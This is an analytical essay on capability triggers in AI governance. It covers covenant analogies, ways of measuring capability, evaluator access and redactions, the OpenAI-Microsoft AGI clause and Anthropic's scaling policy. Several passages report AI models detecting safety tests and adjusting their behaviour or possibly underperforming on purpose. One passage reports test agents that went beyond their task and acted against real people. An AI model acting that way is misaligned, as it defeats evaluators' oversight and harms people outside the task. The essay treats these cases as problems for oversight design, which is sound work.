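Roberts and Sufi (2009), in *Renegotiation of Financial Contracts*, studied loan agreements between American public companies and their lenders. The parties renegotiated more than 90% of the long-term agreements before they were due to end, often changing the amount, the interest rate or the repayment date. Distress or default was rarely the reason. More often, the parties had learned something new about the borrower's credit or prospects, or market conditions had changed. The 90% figure covers every kind of renegotiation, so it is not the share of breaches that lenders waived.

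Breaches are common too. Dichev and Skinner (2002), in *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis*, found that lenders set covenants tightly and use them as "trip wires", and that many companies breach them without being in serious trouble. In practice, a breach of these contracts leads to a negotiation in which the lender has the stronger position. The effects can still be serious. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, found that companies cut their investment sharply after a breach.

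Frequent renegotiation therefore need not mean that a trigger has failed. The lender bears much of the loss if the borrower collapses, so it has good reason to waive harmless breaches and to demand something in return for waiving risky ones. It can also tolerate false alarms because they are easy to waive. Neither advantage carries over to a contract between two AI companies if the danger is to the public, because the party deciding on the waiver would not bear most of the harm.

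Contracts can make some changes harder than others. When several banks lend together, a majority can usually waive a covenant, but reducing the amount owed normally requires the consent of every affected lender. If each of ten lenders independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to a change, a majority will approve it about 97% of the time, but all ten will agree only about 11% of the time. Real lenders influence one another, so the gap is usually smaller, but the voting rule can still matter more than any single lender's view of the change.

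Unanimity also blocks sensible changes, such as removing a badly written test. A more selective rule for an AI trigger would let the parties tighten the terms freely but require an outside body's consent to loosen them. That requirement would have to cover changes to itself, or the parties could delete it and then waive the trigger.

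## Measuring AI capability for a trigger

Even a rule that nobody can waive has no effect if its measure never reaches the threshold. Six measures could serve in an AI trigger, and they differ in how early they give a reading, who holds the data and how an interested party could influence the result.

| Measure | When it gives a reading | Who holds the data | How someone can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
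| Training compute | Before training starts | The developer; cloud companies can check | Train a small model on a large one's output; spend the compute after training |
| Benchmark scores | During training or soon after | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer | Test with little effort; train on the test material |
| Expert red-teaming | Usually in the weeks before release | The developer and the experts it admits | Choose the experts; limit their time or access |
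| Trials of human uplift | Often after release | Whoever runs the trial | Choose the task; recruit too few people |
| Speed-up of AI research | While a model is still in internal use | The developer | Choose the comparison period or the staff to survey |
| Revenue or profit | After release | The developer and its auditors | Change prices, accounting or release dates |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York's laws on the most advanced models set the threshold at 10²⁶.

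An auditor can estimate the figure in two independent ways. One starts from the size of the model and of its training data, which developers count in tokens, or fragments of words:

Training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training data takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. The total can also be estimated from the hardware. If a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice, it reaches 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in 290. A developer that reported a tenth of its true total would have trouble reconciling that figure with its cloud and electricity bills.

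The developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so the Act can require it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Capability tests can't be run that early because the model doesn't exist yet.

Compute measures what went into a model, but the model's ability also depends on much else. The clearest example is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose a developer uses 5 trillion tokens generated by the 200-billion-weight model to train a model with 20 billion weights. Training the small model takes 6 × 10²³ operations. Under the Act's preamble, the work of generating artificial training data also counts, which adds about 2 × 10²⁴. The total is only about a quarter of the European line, although the small model may have acquired much of the large one's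 ability.

A developer can also improve a model's results by using more compute after training. It can let the model work on a problem for longer, have it make many attempts and keep the best, or run many copies as a team. None of this adds to the training total. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that the compute AI companies use to run their own models is something like 10,000 times what ordinary users have.

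A fixed compute threshold also becomes less reliable as training methods improve, because each year a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. A compute threshold is therefore a good trigger for low-burden steps such as notifying a regulator and starting tests. As the sole trigger for a halt, it would stop harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones.

### Tests, trials and business results

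Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks with a score. They are cheap enough to run repeatedly while a model is being trained, but they become too easy as models improve. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, gave an example in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. His colleagues had spent months devising AI research tasks that took skilled people a full working day. Models already did about as well on these tasks as the people did in their first two hours, and he expected the tasks to become too easy soon.

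In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, and it asked for larger surveys. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all had given the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues might still have disagreed. Employees also have a stake in whether their company has to slow down.

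In red-teaming, experts try to get a model to do something dangerous. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments in areas such as cyberattacks, deception and planning laboratory work. If a red team succeeds, that largely settles whether the model has the dangerous capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the developer usually decides how long the experts have and which version of the model they test.

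An uplift trial comes closest to measuring the danger itself. Researchers give one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one. Painter said companies often ask whether tests measure the risk a model adds or only show that it can do what a search engine already made possible.

Such trials are slow, so the developer may have a stronger model by the time the results are in. Small trials can also miss large effects. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without the model and 20% with it. A trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With 75 in each group, the chance is about 41%, so the most likely result would be "no significant difference" even though the model doubled the success rate.

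The speed-up of AI research matters because it affects every other threshold. Painter pointed out that once AI can improve AI, it is hard to put an upper limit on any of a model's abilities. The speed-up can also appear in internal models long before release. But nobody can observe it directly, and estimates depend heavily on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's figure for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis. A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so it invites the same disputes as the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

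Auditors check revenue and profit, as they do bank capital, but all three lag behind events. Revenue and profit also depend on things other than capability, such as prices, competition and whether a company that sells through a partner records the customer's full payment or only its own share. A model that the developer uses only internally earns nothing directly, however capable it is. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of danger, though it can suit a contract that divides money between partners.

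Painter suggested that developers might have to base some triggers on how people use a model, or on reports of incidents. Usage figures could show, for instance, how much of a company's research its models are doing. Incident reports are harder to dispute than test scores, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

If a model scores 60 without having memorised the answers, it can do at least that well, but a developer that wants to avoid a trigger has to show that the model cannot do much better. Painter complained that companies blur the distinction between these claims. A company may describe its tests as an exploration of what a model can do, but a claim of safety requires it to set harder and harder tasks until the model fails. Karnofsky suggested choosing cheap tests that a model would have to pass before it could develop the dangerous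 ability, so that failing them would be strong evidence that the ability is absent.

A model can fail a capability test even when it has the capability, most commonly because of weak elicitation, meaning the testers did too little to draw the capability out. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR less time to test its o3 model than it had given for an earlier model. METR wrote that it expected higher scores to be possible "with more elicitation effort", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also concluded that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk.

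Someone may also add better tools after the test. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that lets the model browse, run programs and keep notes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A score therefore describes a model with a particular harness on a particular date. A trigger should require a new test when the harness improves substantially, even if the model's weights have not changed.

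The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour as a result. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the test report published with the model) recorded more signs of such awareness than for the model's predecessor. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a related trend in its own pre-release tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

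Most of this evidence comes from tests of how a model chooses to behave, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will not necessarily do worse on a test of skill. But a model that can recognise a test could also underperform on purpose, and evaluators cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model was unable or unwilling to do the task. Evaluators are further from knowing how to measure behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests. This is a reason to attach automatic consequences to ability, for which evaluators can at least establish a lower bound.

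Sometimes nobody can run the test. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most testing only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also tightened control of internet access, which it had originally given the agents so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. Safer tests may therefore reveal less of what a model can do. A trigger needs a default for periods when the test is unavailable. The safer default is to treat the last result as out of date and apply any precautions that a positive result would require.

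### Where to put the warning line

Karnofsky's buffer sets the line below the dangerous level, and its size can be estimated with simple figures. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 70, repeated tests of the same model vary with a standard deviation of 5, and weak elicitation lowers the measured score by 8 points.

A model whose true ability is 70 then scores 62 on average. It reaches 70 only if chance adds 8 points, or 1.6 standard deviations, which happens in 5.5% of tests. The trigger therefore misses about 19 in 20 models that are exactly at the dangerous level. Testing three times and acting on any score of 70 or more raises the chance of detection to only 16%.

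With a warning line added at 58, the same model has a 79% chance of reaching it in one round. Over three independent rounds, the chance that it stays below 58 every time is 0.21³, or about 1%, so the warning goes off about 99% of the time.

The lower line also catches weaker models. A fully elicited model whose true ability is 50 reaches 58 in 5.5% of rounds, so about 16% of three-round tests produce at least one false alarm. That is probably acceptable if the warning leads only to more testing and tighter security. For a halt, averaging the three scores would be better. The average reaches 58 about 92% of the time for the model at 70 and 0.3% of the time for the model at 50.

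These figures depend on knowing the size of the elicitation gap. If testers miss 15 points instead of 8, the model at 70 trips the warning line in only 27% of rounds and 62% of three-round tests. A contract can require a second team with different tools to test the same model. If that team's average is 6 points higher over enough rounds, the first team was missing about 6 points, and probably more, since the second team will have missed something too. A second team also makes the rounds more independent, because three rounds by the same people with the same harness share blind spots. If the model is deliberately holding back, repeating the test may not help at all.

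The time between tests also matters. If a model's score rises by 2 points a month and the developer tests every six months, the score can go from 57, just under the warning line, to 69 without anyone noticing.

### What outside evaluators may see

The developer holds most of this information, so a neutral panel can know only what the developer shares or an evaluator finds out. Companies have let evaluators see much more since early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies.

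| Evaluator | What it may see | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions in agreed categories |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, test results and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
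| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | The same, and OpenAI must confirm what its employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | The same, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first of these arrangements, and the company has also engaged SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They saw data on training compute, internal test scores and forecasts of a future model's results, which is most of what a trigger based on research speed-up would need.

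OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said its access was not comparable. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

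Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the evaluators can read employees' Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that this type of work has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo itself considers the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

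For a capability trigger, what evaluators assess matters as much as their access. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, meaning whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would catch them. None of the evaluators is responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### Redactions and delays

METR's work at Anthropic did concern a threshold, and it shows how much evidence a developer can remove when it has the right to redact. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern because publishing details on how to speed up AI research could bring the danger closer.

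METR could still publish its conclusions, even one Anthropic might not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could also say when a redaction affected its findings, and Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. Readers then know that evidence is missing, but they still have to trust the evaluator about what it contained.

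A declarer needs more than that. Transluce's terms suggest a solution. Its complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public sees a redacted version. The complete report could also go to an outside panel under a duty of confidence. This would matter most for models that OpenAI uses only internally, because a new ability is likely to appear there first and Transluce may publish nothing about those models.

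The developer should be allowed to redact the evidence but not the finding itself, because a competitor can copy very little from "the model has crossed the threshold". Delays should be limited more strictly than redactions, because a finding with redacted evidence can still trigger a halt, but a finding that arrives two months late may come after the developer has released the model.

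## Capability triggers in AI contracts

From 2019 to 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, contained a capability trigger. If OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most human work, Microsoft would lose some of its rights to OpenAI's technology. The companies rewrote the clause twice and then removed it. OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI.

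### The 2019 definition

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through OpenAI's public statements. In July 2019 OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. So it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

The contract stayed secret until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (techyes, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter, a statement of its principles, used almost the same words. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones (Ticong,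 *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, 2025).

The definition leaves a lot open. Suppose desk jobs are 40% of all jobs but earn 60% of all wages, and an AI system outperforms humans at every desk job but only at desk jobs. It then outperforms humans at most work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of jobs.

The clause was meant to protect the public by preventing a company like Microsoft from misusing AGI. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019 because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy. By October 2024 AGI seemed less remote, and executives at OpenAI, the company responsible for declaring it, reportedly saw the clause as a way to get a better contract.

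### A threshold of $100 billion

Outsiders know the next version, a 2023 agreement, only from press reports. Under it, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion.

This protected Microsoft from an early declaration, because OpenAI could not cut Microsoft off until the technology could earn enough to give investors their full return. OpenAI gave up some of its bargaining power in the year that Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion.

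The new threshold was numerical but still ambiguous. A system that earns $10 billion a year needs ten years to make $100 billion, but someone could argue on its first day that it already has the *ability* to make that much. If only past profits counted, the clause hardly mattered, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, and Microsoft's access was due to end in 2030 anyway.

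Reports also disagree about how the profit test related to the older definition. The Decoder described the profit test as an additional requirement, which would make the trigger harder to meet, but Ticong described it as an alternative to a board declaration, which would make the trigger easier to meet. One source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with either account.

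### An expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it wanted Microsoft's support. The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October kept the AGI clause but changed both the declaration and the consequence. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. The effects on Microsoft would be smaller than before:

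- Its licence to models and products would last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, with "appropriate safety guardrails".
- It would lose its exclusive rights to the technology, and its Azure cloud service would no longer be the only one offering OpenAI's models to software developers.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first.
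- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI.

Microsoft also received a stake of about 27% in the new company, worth roughly $135 billion, and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI. In return, it supported the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft had kept most of what it valued in the partnership.

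The new contract gave Microsoft a multi-year licence to models built after AGI, which the 2019 contract would have withheld. This removed most of the clause's original purpose, leaving mainly a rule for dividing money and exclusive rights.

A lot of money could still depend on the panel's decision. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, each year of delay in verifying AGI would gain Microsoft $10 billion at OpenAI's expense. An independent panel was therefore an improvement on OpenAI's board. But the companies did not publish the definition the panel would use, who would appoint its members or how long they would have to decide. The announced process also started only when OpenAI declared AGI. The panel could reject a false declaration, but it would have nothing to verify if OpenAI chose not to make one, perhaps because a declaration would bring new regulation.

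The same agreement contained two smaller capability terms. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, a compute threshold would apply to Microsoft's models. The companies said only that the threshold was much larger than the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI could also release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which are not public either.

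### From "unchanged" to removed

On 27 February 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure people that the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft still stood. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it did not change.

Two months later, the companies removed the clause. OpenAI planned to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft was concerned that this might violate their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. That concern was the immediate cause of the change and had nothing to do with AGI. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the changes themselves.

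Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but now have a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity.

OpenAI therefore gained customers on other clouds and a limit on what it owes, but it can no longer end the payments early by declaring AGI. Microsoft's income became more certain, and it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share (20%, according to The Decoder) of its own sales of OpenAI models.

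The announcement does not mention AGI by name. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) inferred from its phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. They are almost certainly right, since the licence and the payments now depend on dates, but the companies have published only a summary of the amended contract.

| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025, unchanged in February 2026 | April 2026 |
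|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Performance compared with humans | Profits that OpenAI's systems could generate | Unpublished definition of AGI | None |
| Threshold | Better at "most economically valuable work" | About $100 billion in total | Unpublished | None |
| Declaration | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, according to reports | OpenAI, then an expert panel | None |
| Consequence | Microsoft loses later technology | The same, by most accounts | Exclusivity, research rights and revenue share end | None; rights and payments end on fixed dates |
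| Amendment rule | The two companies, by agreement | The same | The same | The same |
| Public evidence | The contract | Press reports | The companies' summary | The companies' summary |

### Why it was easy to delete

The amendment rule never changed, so the clause lasted only as long as both companies wanted to keep it. OpenAI had the most to gain from a declaration, and it traded that possibility for immediate benefits. The clause was supposed to protect the public, but nobody outside the two companies had a right to object, demand compensation or read the contract. As in the earlier example of a waiver, both parties could gain from dropping the rule at outsiders' expense, whereas a corporate lender that waives a covenant bears much of the risk itself.

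OpenAI's nonprofit board came closest to representing the public, since its main duty under the charter is to humanity. But the board also oversaw a business that needed money, customers and computing power. A board in that position can honestly conclude that a better commercial deal serves its mission.

There is still a good case for removing the clause. Microsoft was building products on technology it might lose, and OpenAI did not know how long it would have to share its revenue. A dispute over the word "AGI" could have taken years in court. Altman had called it "not a super useful term", and Nadella had dismissed the idea of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone, according to The Decoder. The uncertainty would also have been awkward for new shareholders, and OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing within two months of the change, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed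 confidential IPO* reported.

The clause also gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI, a poor incentive for a company whose announcements affect markets and governments. By 2026 the clause did not require anyone to halt development, add safeguards or tell a regulator. A fixed date is better than a capability threshold for dividing revenue between two companies.

This argument supports the April 2026 decision better than it supports the clause's whole history. The 2019 clause was meant to keep an unusually powerful technology out of one company's commercial control, and a date cannot do that. The companies could have kept that protection and defined it more clearly, but they largely gave it up in October 2025, when they extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI.

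### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment had a milestone with the opposite effect, because reaching it would have brought OpenAI money from Amazon. Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion "when certain conditions are met". Two days earlier, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) had relayed a report that the conditions under negotiation were an AGI milestone or an initial public offering (IPO).

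Amazon's public regulatory filings are heavily redacted, but GeekWire found that either an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would require Amazon to complete its purchase of OpenAI shares. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the definition of that term is redacted. Altman said that OpenAI was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". His statement doesn't rule out AGI as the funding event, because a deal can require payment when AGI is reached without ending then.

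The contract handled some matters better than the published terms of the Microsoft clause:

- The obligation expired on 31 December 2028 if neither event had happened.
- Either company could ask a court to order the other to perform.
- Amazon could buy the shares early if it wanted to.

Amazon used the last option. It completed the investment at the end of July 2026 although neither condition had been met, according to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. People familiar with the deal said Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft. Amazon gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

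Amazon's early payment to OpenAI did not defeat the trigger, because the trigger set the latest point at which Amazon had to pay. This kind of discretion, to do more than the rule requires, is harmless.

### Promises to outsiders

OpenAI's public charter contains a trigger meant to benefit people outside the company. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter suggests a typical threshold, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

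The promise addresses a real danger that developers in a close race will neglect safety. But it names no one to estimate the rival's chances or judge whether the rival is safety-conscious. OpenAI would also lose its business if it concluded that the conditions were met. A rival would probably find the promise hard to enforce, since courts rarely enforce a promise if nobody gave anything in return or relied on it.

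The windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, is more precise. An AI company would commit in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. One suggested threshold was annual profit above 1% of world economic output, or more than $1 trillion today. The proposal is public, but it is only a template until a company signs it.

Profit is a slow measure, but that does little harm here because the company owes a share of that same profit, and the share can rise gradually. A company can still move profits to an affiliate or spend them before they appear in its accounts, so the contract has to cover the whole corporate group. The contract also has to give someone the right to demand the money. If the company can cancel its commitment once the profits arrive, the clause has the same weakness as Microsoft's.

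### What contract law can add

Contract law has tools for several of these problems. The simplest is to replace "AGI" with a defined term that specifies a set of tasks, the model version that testers will use, the required score and the test date. The contract can add a purpose test, like the one in the chip rules, for models that just miss the score.

In expert determination, the parties agree to accept a specialist's answer to a specific question, such as the value of a company's shares. English courts generally uphold the answer even if the expert made a mistake, as long as the expert answered the question in the contract and there was no fraud. The wording of the question is therefore crucial. "Has the model passed these tests?" suits a technical panel much better than "Is this AGI?", which mixes a technical finding with a dispute about what the contract means.

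An expert clause also has to work when one party refuses to cooperate. It can let someone other than the developer refer a model to the panel, have an outside institution fill empty seats, and set a deadline after which the model is treated as having crossed the threshold. The announced terms of the 2025 panel included none of these provisions.

Duties of good faith limit how a party uses its discretion under a contract. American law implies such a duty in every contract. English law has no general equivalent, but English courts often require a party to exercise contractual discretion honestly and rationally. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI merely to escape its obligations to Microsoft, Microsoft could have challenged the declaration on this ground. If a party wrongfully prevents a condition from being met, for example by hiding test results, courts may also refuse to let it benefit. But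 these duties protect the parties from each other and do not stop them from agreeing to delete a clause.

Third-party rights can stop the parties to a contract from renegotiating a capability trigger away. Under the UK's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, an outsider can enforce a term if the contract says so, or if the term is meant to benefit that outsider and nothing in the contract shows that the parties intended otherwise. The contract must identify the outsider by name, class or description. Once the outsider has told the party bound by the term that it accepts the term, the parties normally cannot cancel or weaken that right without the outsider's consent. American courts apply similar principles to "intended beneficiaries", but someone who would benefit only incidentally has no claim.

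The parties can exclude these protections, so the contract's wording matters. It should name a specific body, such as a regulator or an independent charity, because a court would struggle to decide who may sue on behalf of humanity. The body should accept its right to sue in writing on the day the parties sign, and the contract should give the parties no power to remove that right later.

A capability trigger also needs an adequate remedy for breach. The Amazon contract capped damages at the part of the investment that Amazon had not yet paid. That is reasonable for a share purchase, but in a safety contract a cap lets the developer know the most it would have to pay for a breach. If releasing a model early would earn $5 billion and damages are capped at $1 billion, the developer has a reason to break the contract and pay. The outside body therefore needs the right to a court order that stops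 the release.

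## AI company safety frameworks and the laws behind them

An AI company's safety framework, unlike a commercial contract, has no second party who can object to changes. The company makes its promises to the public and can rewrite them alone. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has gone through nine versions since September 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. In November it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, and later that month it announced a pause that the policy did not require.

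### The promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it did not yet have adequate safeguards for them. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

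Version 2.0, in October 2024, relaxed several of these rules. A model that reached the threshold for autonomous abilities now triggered only more testing and faster preparation, instead of automatically triggering ASL-3. Anthropic also gave itself six months between rounds of tests instead of three, and dropped a fixed safety margin between its current models and the thresholds. It admitted at the same time that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the required margin. Its reasons for the changes were sensible, since the deadline had rushed its testers and nobody could calculate a precise margin. But when a company relaxes a requirement it has missed, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a bad rule or excusing its failure to comply.

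A footnote in version 2.0 also allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the total risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, the model was better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold but could not rule it out, so it added filters against dangerous requests and tightened security.

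Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that was about to apply. Version 2.2 excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument may well be right, but Anthropic could make the change without approval from anyone outside the company.

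The activation was still a success for the policy. Anthropic built safeguards because of a threshold it had published beforehand. Anthropic (2026) credited the policy with pushing it to develop better filters and described the cost as reasonable. Since the safeguards were ready when the model was, the activation didn't test whether Anthropic would hold back a finished model.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

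Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic gave four main reasons:

- If one developer stopped while others went on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could do less safety research.
- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, which was too little to prove danger but enough to rule out a strong claim of safety. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.
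- Some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the highest standard of protection for model weights was "currently not possible".
- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had shifted towards competitiveness.

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic after his Carnegie paper and worked on the new version, also argued that rivals would continue if Anthropic stopped. He thought detailed requirements written years in advance had fitted the actual risks badly.

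Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. Some had taken jobs at Anthropic, defended it in public or argued for lighter regulation because they believed the company would stop if it had to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) supports the critics. In it, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that many of the company's thousands of recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. The 2024 footnote weakens the critics' case a little, because it already made an exception for careless rivals. But most people who relied on the promise had probably never read the footnote, and Anthropic would have had to identify a specific danger from a specific competitor to use the exception.

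The argument about rivals is the strongest of the four, although Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It is also a standard example of time inconsistency, because a promise to stop is hardest to keep when competitors are close. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason, because it could equally support acting whenever the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

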